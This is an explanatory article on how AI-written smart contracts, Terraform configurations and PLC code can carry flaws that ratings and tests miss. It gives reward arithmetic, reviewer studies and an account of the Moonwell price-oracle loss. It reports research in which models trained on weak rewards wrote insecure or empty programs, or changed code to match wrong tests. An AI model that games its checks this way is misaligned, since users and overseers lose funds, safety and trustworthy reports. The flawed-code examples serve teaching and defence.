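# Smart contracts, infrastructure code and industrial control code written by AI: harm that human raters and tests miss

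## Three languages whose programs move money, open networks and drive machines

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write programs that directly control money, computer networks and machines. They write Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They write configurations for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, storage and networks in the cloud. They also write Structured Text, a Pascal-like language for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors and drive machinery. One wrong line can empty an account or crush a gripper, even in a program that compiles, passes its tests and satisfies a reviewer. A *harm-bearing output* is a program that does what its user asked, under whatever checks were applied, but carries a security flaw or a physical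 risk. Developers train language models largely on people's judgements and test results. If neither reveals the flaw, training may do nothing to discourage it, and how many such flaws other checking tools could catch is an open question.

All three are domain-specific languages, which give up generality to describe one kind of task concisely. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 such languages, including these three. Averaged over languages and models, 31.37% of outputs passed the syntax check and 11.64% did the task correctly. The models ranged from the small Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7, and the study left out the closed frontier models, so these pass rates are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The gap between the two figures matters more here, because a program can be valid Solidity or Terraform and still do the wrong thing.

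### Solidity

A smart contract is a program that sits at an address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It has code and data, and it can hold a balance. The Ethereum documentation's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine, which releases a snack in response to the right money and selection, without a shopkeeper's approval.

A person uses a contract by sending it a transaction, which is a signed message. According to *Transactions*, from the same documentation, the message identifies the sender and the contract, and it can carry an amount of ether (Ethereum's currency) and a field of data. The first four bytes of the data select the function to run, and the rest supply its arguments. The sender also pays for gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. If the gas runs out before the contract finishes, the network reverses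 every change the contract had made. A contract can call other contracts during the same transaction, and often has to, because it cannot itself look up anything outside the blockchain. For example, a lending contract that needs a token's price calls a *price oracle*, a contract that reports an asset's price to other contracts.

Here is part of a contract that holds its users' deposits. It adapts an example of faulty code from the *Security Considerations* chapter of the Solidity language manual.

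```solidity
mapping(address => uint) balance;

function withdraw() public {
    uint owed = balance[msg.sender];
    (bool sent, ) = msg.sender.call{value: owed}("");
    require(sent);
    balance[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

The function looks up what it owes the caller (`msg.sender`), pays, and then sets the caller's record to zero, which is the wrong order. If the caller is itself a contract, the payment triggers that contract's code, which can call `withdraw` again before the last line has run. The record still shows the full amount, so the function pays again. Suppose an attacker has deposited 1 ether and other people have deposited 9. Ten nested calls take all 10. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy, and the fix is to set the record to zero before paying. In 2016 an attacker used it against The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract, and took 3.6 million ether, according to Ethereum's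 guide *Smart contract security*.

Any account on the network can call a function marked `public`, unless the function checks who is calling. Variables marked `private` are still readable on the blockchain, so developers can't rely on secrecy either. Do, Sohrabi and Hassan (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* that an attacker can copy the contract, test an attack on it offline, and send the real transaction only once the attack works.

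The defender has fewer options because nobody can edit the code at an address after deployment. *Upgrading smart contracts* describes the usual workaround, a proxy. Users call one contract, which holds the data and forwards each call to a second contract, which holds the logic. To upgrade, the developer points the proxy at a new second contract. Anyone who controls the pointer also controls the money, so some projects impose a waiting period on upgrades. This also delays urgent repairs, and most stolen funds are never recovered.

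### Terraform

A Terraform configuration is declarative. Its author describes the infrastructure that should exist, and Terraform works out the steps. The following lines ask for a storage bucket, a container for files, on Amazon's cloud:

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-quarterly-reports"
}
```

A plug-in called a provider turns this description into requests to Amazon's systems. *What is Terraform?*, by the tool's maker, HashiCorp, also describes a state file in which Terraform records the real objects it manages. On a second run, Terraform checks this file and finds that the bucket already exists.

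The example specifies almost none of the bucket's settings. The provider or the cloud service fills in the rest with defaults, which a reviewer who reads only the file can't see. Amazon keeps no old versions of overwritten files unless the owner turns versioning on. Since April 2023 it has also blocked public access to new buckets unless the owner lifts the block, so the same lines create a better-protected bucket today than they did in 2022.

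Several steps come between the text and the real bucket. The first, `validate`, checks the file's syntax and internal consistency, including the names and types of its settings. It does not contact the cloud provider, according to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*. Next, `plan` reads the existing objects, compares them with the configuration and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy, without making any of those changes. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that this list, called the *plan*, can go out of date if someone else alters the system in the meantime. Finally, `apply` carries out the plan.

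None of these steps checks whether the result is wise. A firewall rule that opens port 22, which servers use for remote login, to the whole internet is as valid as one that opens it to a single office. Companies therefore write rules about what infrastructure is permitted, a practice called *policy as code*. They use a formal language such as Rego, which a program called Open Policy Agent evaluates. A policy might require every bucket to block public access. In HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, policies run only on successful plans, according to the company's *View policy enforcement results*, although a newer type of policy can also run during setup or after `apply`. A team can decide for each policy whether a failure stops the run before Terraform builds anything.

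*TerraFormer* (Jana, Davidson and colleagues, 2026), a study that trains models to write Terraform, orders the checks from least to most strict: `validate`, then `plan`, then a Rego policy specific to the task. It calls a configuration *deployable* when its plan succeeds. Other researchers use the word only for a configuration that somebody has deployed, which is a harder test.

### Programmable logic controllers

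A PLC runs its whole program repeatedly, often many times a second. In each pass, called a *scan cycle*, the controller reads its inputs, runs the program and writes its outputs to the motors and valves. The machinery responds, the sensors detect the change, and the next scan reads the new inputs. Variables keep their values between scans, so the program can act on a button press even after the button is released.

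Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, give the example of a gripper that must take hold of a workpiece before a lift rises. In Structured Text, a faulty version could look like this:

```
CloseGripper := (StartButton OR CloseGripper) AND NOT ReleaseButton;
GripTimer(IN := CloseGripper, PT := T#500MS);
RaiseLift := GripTimer.Q;
```

Once the operator presses the start button, the first line keeps `CloseGripper` true by reading the value the controller stored on the previous scan. `CloseGripper` turns false only when someone presses release. The second line runs a timer, whose output `GripTimer.Q` becomes true after the gripper command has been on for 500 milliseconds. The third line then raises the lift.

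If the gripper closes in 400 milliseconds, everything works. If it takes 600, which may be well within its normal range, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The program issued its commands in the right order, but it treated half a second of waiting as proof that the gripper had closed. The remedy is sensor feedback, and a careful engineer would add an *interlock*, a condition that blocks a dangerous action until the machine is in a safe state:

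```
RaiseLift := GripTimer.Q AND PartGripped AND GuardClosed;
```

`PartGripped` comes from a sensor in the gripper and `GuardClosed` from a switch on the safety door. The lift still waits half a second, but it now also stays down until the sensor detects a gripped part and the switch detects a closed door. A tester who runs the program can find the original fault only on the real machine or in a simulation where the gripper can be slow.

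### How developers train models on ratings and on test results

To train a model on preferences, a developer has it write two answers to the same request and asks a person, or sometimes another model, to pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to build a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer and scores each answer accordingly. This score is called the *preference reward*. The original model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some methods skip the second model and learn from the choices directly. In either case, the training signal can contain only what the judges noticed and cared about when they chose.

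Code can also be scored without a judge. The developer compiles the output, deploys it or runs it against tests, and converts the result into a number, such as the share of tests passed. This number is called an *execution reward*. A common way to use it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "policy" means the model being trained, not rules for infrastructure. The model writes several programs, perhaps eight, for one prompt, and the developer's system scores each. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the programs that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce those that scored below it.

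### Tools that look for flaws

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Slither, a static analyser for Solidity, takes only seconds to check a contract for known flaw patterns. A classic example is making a payment before updating a record, as `withdraw` does. Some of Slither's alarms are false, and *A guide to smart contract security tools*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, rates it as less suitable for complex checks such as arithmetic. Policy scanners such as Checkov, Trivy and KICS similarly check infrastructure code against fixed catalogues of security rules.

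Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of random or semi-random inputs. The useful form for contracts is *invariant fuzzing*. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state, such as "the contract never owes more than it holds". The developer writes the invariant, and a fuzzer such as Echidna tries many sequences of transactions to find one that breaks it. A run takes minutes. Every failure it reports is a real violation, because the fuzzer has the transactions that caused it. A run that finds no failures proves little, because the fuzzer may not have tried the right sequence.

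Symbolic execution replaces concrete inputs with unknowns. *Formal verification of smart contracts* gives the example of a function that fails when its input is greater than 5 and less than 10. Solidity's ordinary whole numbers run up to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, and only four of them trigger the failure, so random guesses are very unlikely to find one. A symbolic tool collects the conditions along each path through the code and passes them to a solver, which returns a value such as 7. If the tool checks every path and finds no violation, it has proved the property. This can take hours, and the tool may reach its time limit before it finishes checking complicated code.

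Model checking starts from a mathematical description of the program as a set of states and the steps between them. (The "model" is this description, not a language model.) An algorithm explores the states that the program can reach and either finds a route to a forbidden state or shows that no such route exists. The method suits PLC programs fairly well, since each scan is a step from one state to the next. The difficulty is the number of states, since thirty on/off variables already allow more than a billion combinations. Practical tools therefore simplify the description, and the result applies to the simplified program under the assumptions its author made about the machinery.

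### Functional tests and safety properties

A functional test of `withdraw` might have one user deposit 1 ether and withdraw it, then confirm that the ether arrived and that the user's record reads zero. The faulty function passes this test and would pass it with a hundred honest users, because each of those runs ends correctly. The flaw shows only when a caller behaves in a way the tester did not think of.

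A *safety property* is a claim that no possible run of a program ever reaches a bad state. A functional test establishes only that the few runs a tester chose give the right result. For the deposit contract, the safety property is that no series of calls, by anyone, leaves it owing more than it holds, and ten nested withdrawals are enough to violate it.

The contents of *R* depend on the language. In Solidity, *R* includes calls from contracts written to attack the program. For the lift, it includes every closing time within the gripper's normal range. For a storage bucket, it includes requests from strangers, none of which should return a private file.

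Adding more ordinary tests may not help. *A guide to smart contract security tools* reports that, across dozens of security reviews, the share of code covered by unit tests (small tests of single functions) had no effect on the number or severity of the flaws that reviewers found. Benchmarks have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues count a Solidity answer as correct if it passes the tests in its repository, and a Terraform answer as correct if it satisfies policy checks written for the task. "Correct" therefore means different things in the two languages, and neither meaning covers a danger that nobody wrote a check for.

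Safety checks also miss some faults, because a program can satisfy its safety properties without doing its job. A contract that refuses every withdrawal meets the rule against paying out too much, and a lift that never moves meets the rule against rising too early. A developer who rewarded a model for safety alone could end up with programs like these, so the functional tests have to stay.

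## Why preference ratings and test results can leave the flaw unpenalised

Training discourages a flaw only if programs with the flaw tend to score lower than programs without it. Neither a preference reward nor an execution reward guarantees this, and a little arithmetic shows why. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO-Sol*, give a convenient example, a Solidity function that sends a contract's whole balance to whatever address the caller names. It opens with this line:

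```solidity
require(msg.sender == owner, "not owner");
```

The line is a *guard*, a check that stops the program from acting unless some condition holds. Without it, anyone can take the money, but the program still compiles and looks the same when the owner calls it. Models sometimes omit such checks from the contracts they write.

### How a preference reward forms

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

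```
P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a - r_b)
sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))
```

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training works backwards, from the choices to the scores. Suppose raters compare the same two programs many times and prefer a in a share p of the comparisons. If d stands for r_a − r_b, the best-fitting d is the one that maximises

```
p * ln(sigmoid(d)) + (1 - p) * ln(1 - sigmoid(d))
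```

The slope of this expression is p − sigmoid(d), so the expression peaks where sigmoid(d) = p, which is at d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Let a be the withdrawal function without its guard and b the function with it. If raters can't see that the guard is missing, they choose each about half the time, so d = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the two programs get the same score. If raters also like short code and pick the unguarded version 60% of the time, d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, and the dangerous program scores higher. These percentages are made up to illustrate the formula.

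Training can amplify a gap as small as 0.405. Preference training normally includes a setting, β, that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, it multiplies the odds of the model writing a rather than b by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). When p is 0.5, the factor is 1, so a model that omitted the guard half the time before training still does. When p is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a common value, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the same model would omit the guard about 98% of the time.

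Real training stops short of the optimum. A reward model also scores each program partly by its similarity to others, so it may have learned from other pairs that owner checks are good. Raters could also favour the program with extra checks, if they take them as a sign of care. But a preference for shorter code would be especially harmful here, because most security fixes add code, as Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*.

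### What human reviewers notice

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring directly how often people notice that one program is less secure than another. They collected 207 pairs of Python programs, one vulnerable and one repaired, and had three developers from a team of 18 judge each pair for security. The majority verdict was "equally secure" for 73.9% of the pairs, and no developer reported low confidence. With ties counted as half right, the developers scored 59.7% on security, compared with 84.9% when they judged which of two programs was correct.

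These figures imply that the developers picked the secure program in about 23% of pairs and the vulnerable one in about 3%. They seldom saw a difference, but were usually right when they did. If ties count as coin flips, the Bradley-Terry formula turns 59.7% into a gap of about 0.39 in favour of the secure program, and 84.9% into a gap of about 1.73 in favour of the correct one. The preference for the secure program is weak even though these developers were thinking about security, and a rater who simply picks the answer they would rather use has other things to weigh.

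One reason people miss these flaws is that the fault is often a line that isn't there. Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024), in *Defying the Odds*, asked 35 developers to review a small marketplace contract for Solana, a blockchain whose contracts developers write in Rust. The researchers did not mention security. They had planted a different type of flaw in each of three files, along with distractions such as bad variable names:

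| Flaw | Developers who found it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| No check that the account's holder had signed the transaction, so an attacker could force a sale | 4 |
| A call to an outside contract without checking which contract it was | 2 |
| Two calculations that could overflow | 4 found one, none found both |

Twenty-eight of the 35 developers found none of the flaws, and 29 would have released at least one of the files. Afterwards, 25 said they were fairly or completely confident they could explain and handle missing signature checks. Five people had misunderstood the task, but leaving them out hardly changes the result.

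The same researchers, however, found very few of these flaws in use. They searched all 6,324 contracts then deployed on Solana for the unchecked outside call and found it in 14. They attribute much of this to Anchor, a programming framework behind more than 88% of the contracts, which checks ownership and signatures automatically. Safe defaults can apparently make up for a lot of poor reviewing, and models that write with such a framework should benefit too, at least for the checks it covers.

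Specialist knowledge also matters. In *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers* (2022), the researchers did ask participants to look for security issues, and gave them 25 minutes for the review. About 55% found at least one of the two flaws, and 28% found both. Six of the eight people who found both had formal training in smart contracts. Of the 13 who found neither, ten had learned from informal sources such as YouTube and Stack Overflow.

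Reviewers' lack of attention to security is also part of the problem. In the experiment in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), participants first reviewed a code change without knowing that the study was about security. The change contained everything they needed to spot a missing input check. The researchers then revealed the study's purpose and offered a second look. Several developers missed an easy flaw the first time, and a significant portion of them found it once they knew it was there, according to the summary in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). A follow-up with 150 participants, *Less is More* (2022), tested security instructions and checklists, and its results suggest that prompting reviewers to think about security can help them detect flaws. Companies that collect ratings could cheaply prompt their raters in the same way.

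Instructions can't help when the danger depends on something outside the text. A reviewer can't see the cloud provider's defaults in the Terraform example, or learn from the lift program that the gripper sometimes takes 600 milliseconds. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study spent about nine minutes on each security judgement, but an attack may come months later, and nobody goes back to correct the rating. Even a professional audit did not prevent a price error at the lending service Moonwell in February 2026.

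In the most recent of these studies, *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them do security-relevant tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None stated a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. Developers who had learned to program before AI tools were common did not reliably do better on security than those who had always used them. The study is small, but it is relevant to any company that assumes users prefer the code they accept.

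### Models as raters

Developers can also use a model as the rater. On Liu and colleagues' security pairs, the best models of 2024 did far better than people, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 98.1% and Llama-3.1-405B 99.0%. However, their prompt specified security as the criterion. Without a criterion in the prompt, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and from 91.8% to 73.9% for two smaller models that the researchers had trained as raters. The test was also fairly easy, since a static analyser had already caught every flaw in it.

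Models can often recognise flaws in code they wrote themselves. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 programs whose vulnerabilities a solver had proved and asked the model that wrote each one to review its security. The models identified 70 of the 89. The static analyser CodeQL found none in the full set of 90. If models have this knowledge but don't use it while writing, a rater model told to look for security flaws could give training a useful signal.

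Judging one program alone is harder than comparing two. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, asked GPT-5.2 whether individual programs were vulnerable. It was right 61% of the time when given the source code and 88% when given a record of the program running on a test input. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that this older commercial tool often missed serious flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and commented mostly on style and typing errors.

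### Preference training on Solidity and Terraform

A few researchers have tried preference training in these languages. They built the preference pairs themselves or with tools, so no human rater had to notice flaws. They mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

Peng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Preference-Driven Methodology for High-Quality Solidity Code Generation*, had 16 models write 104,640 Solidity functions and kept the 12,096 that passed their tests. They built preference pairs from these by comparing test results, gas use and Slither's findings. The final set had 6,520 pairs about correctness and only 533 about security. Training raised the Qwen-7B-based model's security score over five attempts from 11.8% to 62.5%. It also raised the test score from 16.7% to 66.7%, so some of the security gain may have come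 from learning to write working contracts.

The paper's method also adds a security bonus to the loss that training minimises. In the formula as printed, the bonus depends only on the labels attached to each pair, not on the model, so it can't affect what the model learns. The model can therefore learn about security only from the choice of pairs, which depends on what Slither can detect.

Wang and colleagues started from 5,470 Solidity requirements with reference contracts. They introduced security flaws into copies of the contracts, for instance by deleting the owner check in the example above. They then used the original as the preferred answer and the flawed copy as the rejected one, so raters did not have to notice the missing line. But they measured only how closely the trained models' contracts resembled the references. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the full method, which also used retrieved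 examples in an earlier training stage, raised a word-overlap score from 36.0 to 41.3. A contract without its owner check resembles the reference almost perfectly, so these scores don't show whether the models now write more guards.

For a course project in 2025, two Stanford students trained a small model (DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters) on 320 preference pairs to correct GPT-4o's Terraform drafts. The prompts and preferred answers came from a public benchmark and its reference configurations, and the rejected answers were GPT-4o's drafts. GPT-4o's drafts passed Terraform's `validate` check 35.7% of the time. The small model's corrections passed 39.7% of the time before training and 41.6% after.

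The students blamed the small number of pairs and the subtle differences within them. It may matter more that only 58.6% of the preferred configurations passed `validate`, since one answer can be better than another when both are broken. The students had also planned to check the output against Rego policies but dropped the idea because each run took too long. Their results therefore cover syntax but not exposed buckets or open ports.

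### How an execution reward forms

With an execution reward, GRPO decides how strongly to encourage or discourage each program in a group by computing its *advantage*:

```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose the model writes eight versions of the lift program. The developer tests each in a simple simulation by pressing the start button and checking that the lift rises. Four programs have the same flaw as the faulty version, waiting half a second without checking the grip. They pass because the simulated gripper always closes in 400 milliseconds. The other four have a guard that waits for proof of a grip. Two of these read a switch in the gripper, which the simulation includes, so they pass. The other two read a sensor that detects the workpiece. Nobody thought to simulate that sensor, so its input stays false, the guard holds the lift down, and they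 fail.

Six programs earn 1 and two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433.

| Programs | Test | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 without a guard | pass | 1 | +0.577 |
| 2 with a guard | pass | 1 | +0.577 |
| 2 with a guard | fail | 0 | −1.732 |

The unguarded programs average +0.577. The guarded ones average (2 × 0.577 − 2 × 1.732) / 4, which is −0.577. Training on this group therefore pushes the model away from guards, even though every test result was accurate. Like the 60% figure, this group is a hypothetical example.

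A less dramatic case may be more common. If the simulation included both sensors, all eight programs would pass and every reward would equal the mean. The model would then learn nothing from the group and would keep writing the faulty version as often as before.

### Evidence from training on tests alone

The closest real experiment comes from Python. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO, an older method of reinforcement learning than GRPO. In one version of the experiment, the reward came only from functional tests. The researchers then ran a detector that looks for security flaws. These are their results on a set of database tasks where the danger is SQL injection:

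| Model size (parameters) | Passed functional tests, before → after | No flaw detected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 41.2% → 77.6% | 54.1% → 4.7% |
| 3 billion | 60.0% → 85.9% | 45.9% → 8.2% |
| 7 billion | 64.7% → 87.1% | 88.2% → 5.9% |

The largest model mostly wrote safe queries before training and almost never did afterwards. One plausible reason is that pasting the user's input straight into the query is an easy way to get the right answer, and code that does this still passes tests with ordinary inputs.

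The detector tends to raise false alarms, so the true figures after training may be somewhat less bad. But it was not part of this reward, so the model had not learned to game it. A stronger reason for caution is that security did not collapse on every set of tasks. On a broader set covering 17 types of weakness, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on functional tests rose from 29.9% to 78.0%, while its share of programs with no detected flaw fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%.

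Newer and much larger models show a similar gap, although nobody outside the companies that make them can say how far their training caused it. Le and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 as a coding agent on 186 Python tasks, and it passed the functional tests on 68.8% of them and the security tests on 20.3%. According to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), roughly half of the working programs on BaxBench, a benchmark of whole server programs, were exploitable. Gonzalez Ayala (2026), in *The Security of LLM-Generated Code*, examined 4,800 snippets from three models of early 2026 and found only a moderate correlation between correctness and security, both of which were scored by other models.

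### Would better tests solve the problem?

Stronger tests could clearly penalise the missing guard. The lift's developer could simulate both sensors and add a run in which the gripper takes 600 milliseconds. The four guarded programs would then pass and the other four would fail. The rewards would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO would give each guarded program an advantage of +1 and each unguarded one −1.

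Yao and colleagues' results partly support this reply. They also trained models on functional tests combined with safety tests. On the SQL tasks, which involve one well-understood flaw, the 7-billion-parameter model then wrote code with no detected flaw 89.4% of the time, against 5.9% with functional tests alone. On the broader set, which covers a mixture of flaws, the gain was much smaller, from 34.8% to 47.0%. Using the detector as the reward reached 82.9% there, though that comparison favours the detector because it also did the scoring.

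A test can check a property only if somebody has stated that property first. A developer who writes a test with a slow gripper has already realised that grippers can be slow. Training also needs such tests for thousands of tasks. Wu and colleagues, who needed a reward for 24,000 prompts, judged that thorough test suites are often too expensive to build at this scale.

Security tests written by a model can show improvement even when the code has got worse. Le and colleagues compared several ways of giving GPT-5.4-mini security feedback over five rounds of repairs. In one, an attacking model wrote complete security tests, including the expected results. The share of programs that were secure by these tests rose by 11.8 percentage points, but the share that were both working and secure by the benchmark's hidden tests fell by 1.7 points. The attacking model often got the expected results wrong,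 so GPT-5.4-mini changed the code to match those errors.

In the researchers' own system, FALCON, the attacking model only proposes attacks. The system runs them and passes a record of each run to 21 hand-written detectors, and a model judges the unclear cases. This raised the hidden score from 61.3% to 86.6%. The researchers wrote the detectors from entries in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. People still had to state the properties, but once for each type of flaw instead of once for each program, which makes the work manageable. As a GRPO reward for a 7-billion-parameter model, FALCON reached 68.7% on the hidden measure, compared with 57.1% for a static analyser and 54.5% for a learned security score. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the static and learned rewards kept rising late in training while the hidden score declined.

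This approach would carry over only partly to the three languages. Reentrancy and open ports are general types of flaw, and tools have rules for them. But the rule that a particular contract must never owe more than it holds depends on how that contract keeps its accounts, and the gripper's closing time is specific to one machine. No catalogue contains these facts, so someone who knows them has to write them down before a test can check them.

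A stricter check has its own risks. If it wrongly rejects safe programs, training repeatedly penalises them. Le and colleagues worried that this would produce over-defensive code that does less of what it is meant to do, so during training they lowered the reward only when a run showed an actual violation. If the check wrongly accepts bad programs, the model can learn to exploit the error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows how realistic bugs in checking programs lead to high rewards for wrong answers, and recommends fuzzing the checkers before training starts.

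Rewarding safety alone has also failed in practice. When Yao and colleagues tried it in early experiments, their model learned to write empty programs. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, found a similar problem in four published methods for making models write safer code. Some of the "secure" programs had lost the lines that performed the task. Earlier evaluations missed this because they measured security and function on different sets of tasks.

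### The missing experiment

Yao and colleagues trained a model to write SQL using functional tests alone and counted its security flaws before and after. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for Solidity, Terraform or Structured Text, or an equivalent experiment with human preferences. Peng and colleagues included Slither's results in their preference pairs from the start, Wang and colleagues did not measure security, and the Stanford students measured syntax. Engineers have rated controller code written by models, but those ratings don't show what training on them would do.

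The claim that ordinary training leaves these flaws in place, or makes them more common, is therefore a reasonable inference from the formulas, studies of reviewers and experiments in Python. A small laboratory could test it for Solidity by training a small open model on functional tests and counting the owner checks it writes before and after training.

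## A price error that passed tests and an audit: Moonwell, February 2026

Moonwell is a lending service that runs as smart contracts on the blockchains Base, Optimism and Moonbeam. Its users deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another against it. The contracts use price oracles to value the collateral. On 15 February 2026, one of these oracles began reporting a price of $1.12 for a token worth about $2,200. The change that introduced the error listed Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, as a co-author.

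### From the proposal to the liquidations

The token was cbETH, which the exchange Coinbase issues. Each cbETH represents ether that Coinbase has staked, meaning locked up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. The rewards accumulate, so one cbETH is worth more than one ether. In February it was worth about 1.12 ether.

The error came from a routine upgrade, governance proposal MIP-X43. When a price oracle reports a new price, bots compete to profit from it, usually by closing loans that have become too risky. MIP-X43 was meant to let Moonwell keep some of that profit by placing new contracts around its price feeds from Chainlink, a supplier of price data. One of Moonwell's core contributors submitted the code as pull request 578, a proposed change that others can review before it is added to the main code.

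The most detailed account, Rekt's anonymously written *Moonwell*, reports that GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the change, and the proposal passed with 99.1% of the vote. It took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February, and bots began seizing cbETH in the same block (a batch of transactions that the network processes together).

Four minutes later Anthias Labs, which managed risk for Moonwell, noticed the wrong price and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to 0.01. This stopped people from opening new positions but didn't protect existing borrowers, because a liquidator repays a loan and doesn't need to take one out. Only a corrected price oracle could help them. In its post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, Moonwell blamed the delay on "a five-day governance voting and timelock period, which could not be bypassed."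 The timelock, a compulsory waiting period for upgrades, kept the wrong price in place.

### The missing multiplication

Moonwell needed the price of cbETH in dollars, which takes two numbers:

```
1.12 ETH per cbETH  x  about $1,964 per ETH  =  about $2,200 per cbETH
```

(The ether price here is implied by the other two figures.) The new price oracle returned only the first number, which the lending contracts read as $1.12, so the reported price was too low by a factor of nearly 2,000.

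A loan on such a service stays open as long as the collateral is worth comfortably more than the debt. If the collateral's value falls too far, anyone may act as a liquidator, repaying some of the debt and taking collateral of equal value, usually with a small bonus. This normally protects the lenders. But the contracts calculate "equal value" from the reported price, so a liquidator could now take one cbETH by repaying about $1.12.

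Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. The contracts now value the collateral at $11.20, so the loan can be liquidated. If we ignore the bonus, a bot repays $11.20 and takes all 10 cbETH, gaining $21,988.80. The borrower has lost $22,000 of collateral but still has the $10,000, so is $12,000 worse off. No collateral secures the remaining $9,988.80 of debt, and the borrower has no reason to repay it. The lending service bears the loss from this *bad debt*.

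Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH in all. At the reported price that cost them about $1,230 in repayments, for tokens worth about $2.4 million.

Some users exploited the error by depositing a little collateral and borrowing cbETH, which the contracts now treated as nearly worthless. A user with $100 of correctly priced collateral, allowed to borrow 80% of its value, could have borrowed 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000.

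Rekt's breakdown of Moonwell's $1.78 million in bad debt suggests that more of it came from this second route. About $1,033,000 was owed in cbETH, $479,000 in tokenised ether, $233,000 in the dollar-linked token USDC, and $34,000 in eight other currencies. The false price was too low, which made cbETH debts look smaller, so it would not have caused the liquidation of people who owed cbETH. The cbETH portion, 58% of the total, therefore probably came mostly from users who borrowed at the false price. The liquidations would then account for most of the other $746,000.

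According to the exchange MEXC's summary of Moonwell's recovery proposal, roughly 181 borrowers lost about $2.68 million in liquidations between 14 and 18 February. That is more than 1,096 cbETH were worth, so the two figures can't cover quite the same losses. Moonwell proposed to repay about $310,000 at once and the rest over 12 months from fees and other future income. The Cryptonomist (2026) reported that the plan still needed a vote.

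### What each check could see

Moonwell did have tests. Rekt lists four things that Claude contributed to the pull request, and one of them was a stricter test of the reported price:

```solidity
assertTrue(answer > 0);
```

This line catches a negative price, which would be a real fault, but it accepts any positive number, including 1.12. Many unit tests of contracts also replace the price feed with a stand-in that returns a number the tester chose. Such a test can show that a contract handles a price properly, but not that the real feed reports a different one.

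Copilot and the human reviewers had the text of the change, but to spot the error they had to know that this feed gives an exchange rate in ether and that the lending contracts expect dollars. The voters were even further from the code, and their 99.1% approval mostly shows that they trusted the reviewers.

An outside auditor may have missed the error too. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, says the change "reportedly" passed a third-party audit. It is unclear how thorough that audit was. In an earlier review of Moonwell's code, in February 2025, one engineer from the security firm Halborn had three days and examined only the contracts that Moonwell had placed in scope. An audit with similar limits could easily leave out the settings that connect a market to its price feed.

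The faulty change passed its tests and its reviewers approved it, so it would have scored well if a developer had used these checks as a training reward.

### Why a pattern-based analyser has little to flag

Here is a simplified version of the mistake, followed by the correct calculation:

```solidity
price = ethPerCbEth;                       // deployed
price = ethPerCbEth * usdPerEth / 1e18;    // intended
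```

Solidity has no fractions, so contracts commonly store 1.12 as 1.12 × 10¹⁸ and divide by 10¹⁸ (`1e18`) after multiplying two such numbers. All the variables have the same type, `uint256`, a whole number that can't be negative, so the compiler accepts both lines. A static analyser such as Slither has little to flag here, since copying one number into another is very common in code. The first line would be correct in a market that kept its accounts in ether.

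The mistake may not have involved arithmetic. Moonwell called it a misconfiguration, and Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy, who examined the pull request afterwards, described it as a wrong address for a price oracle. An analyser would have even less information for detecting that kind of mistake, because one valid address looks much like another.

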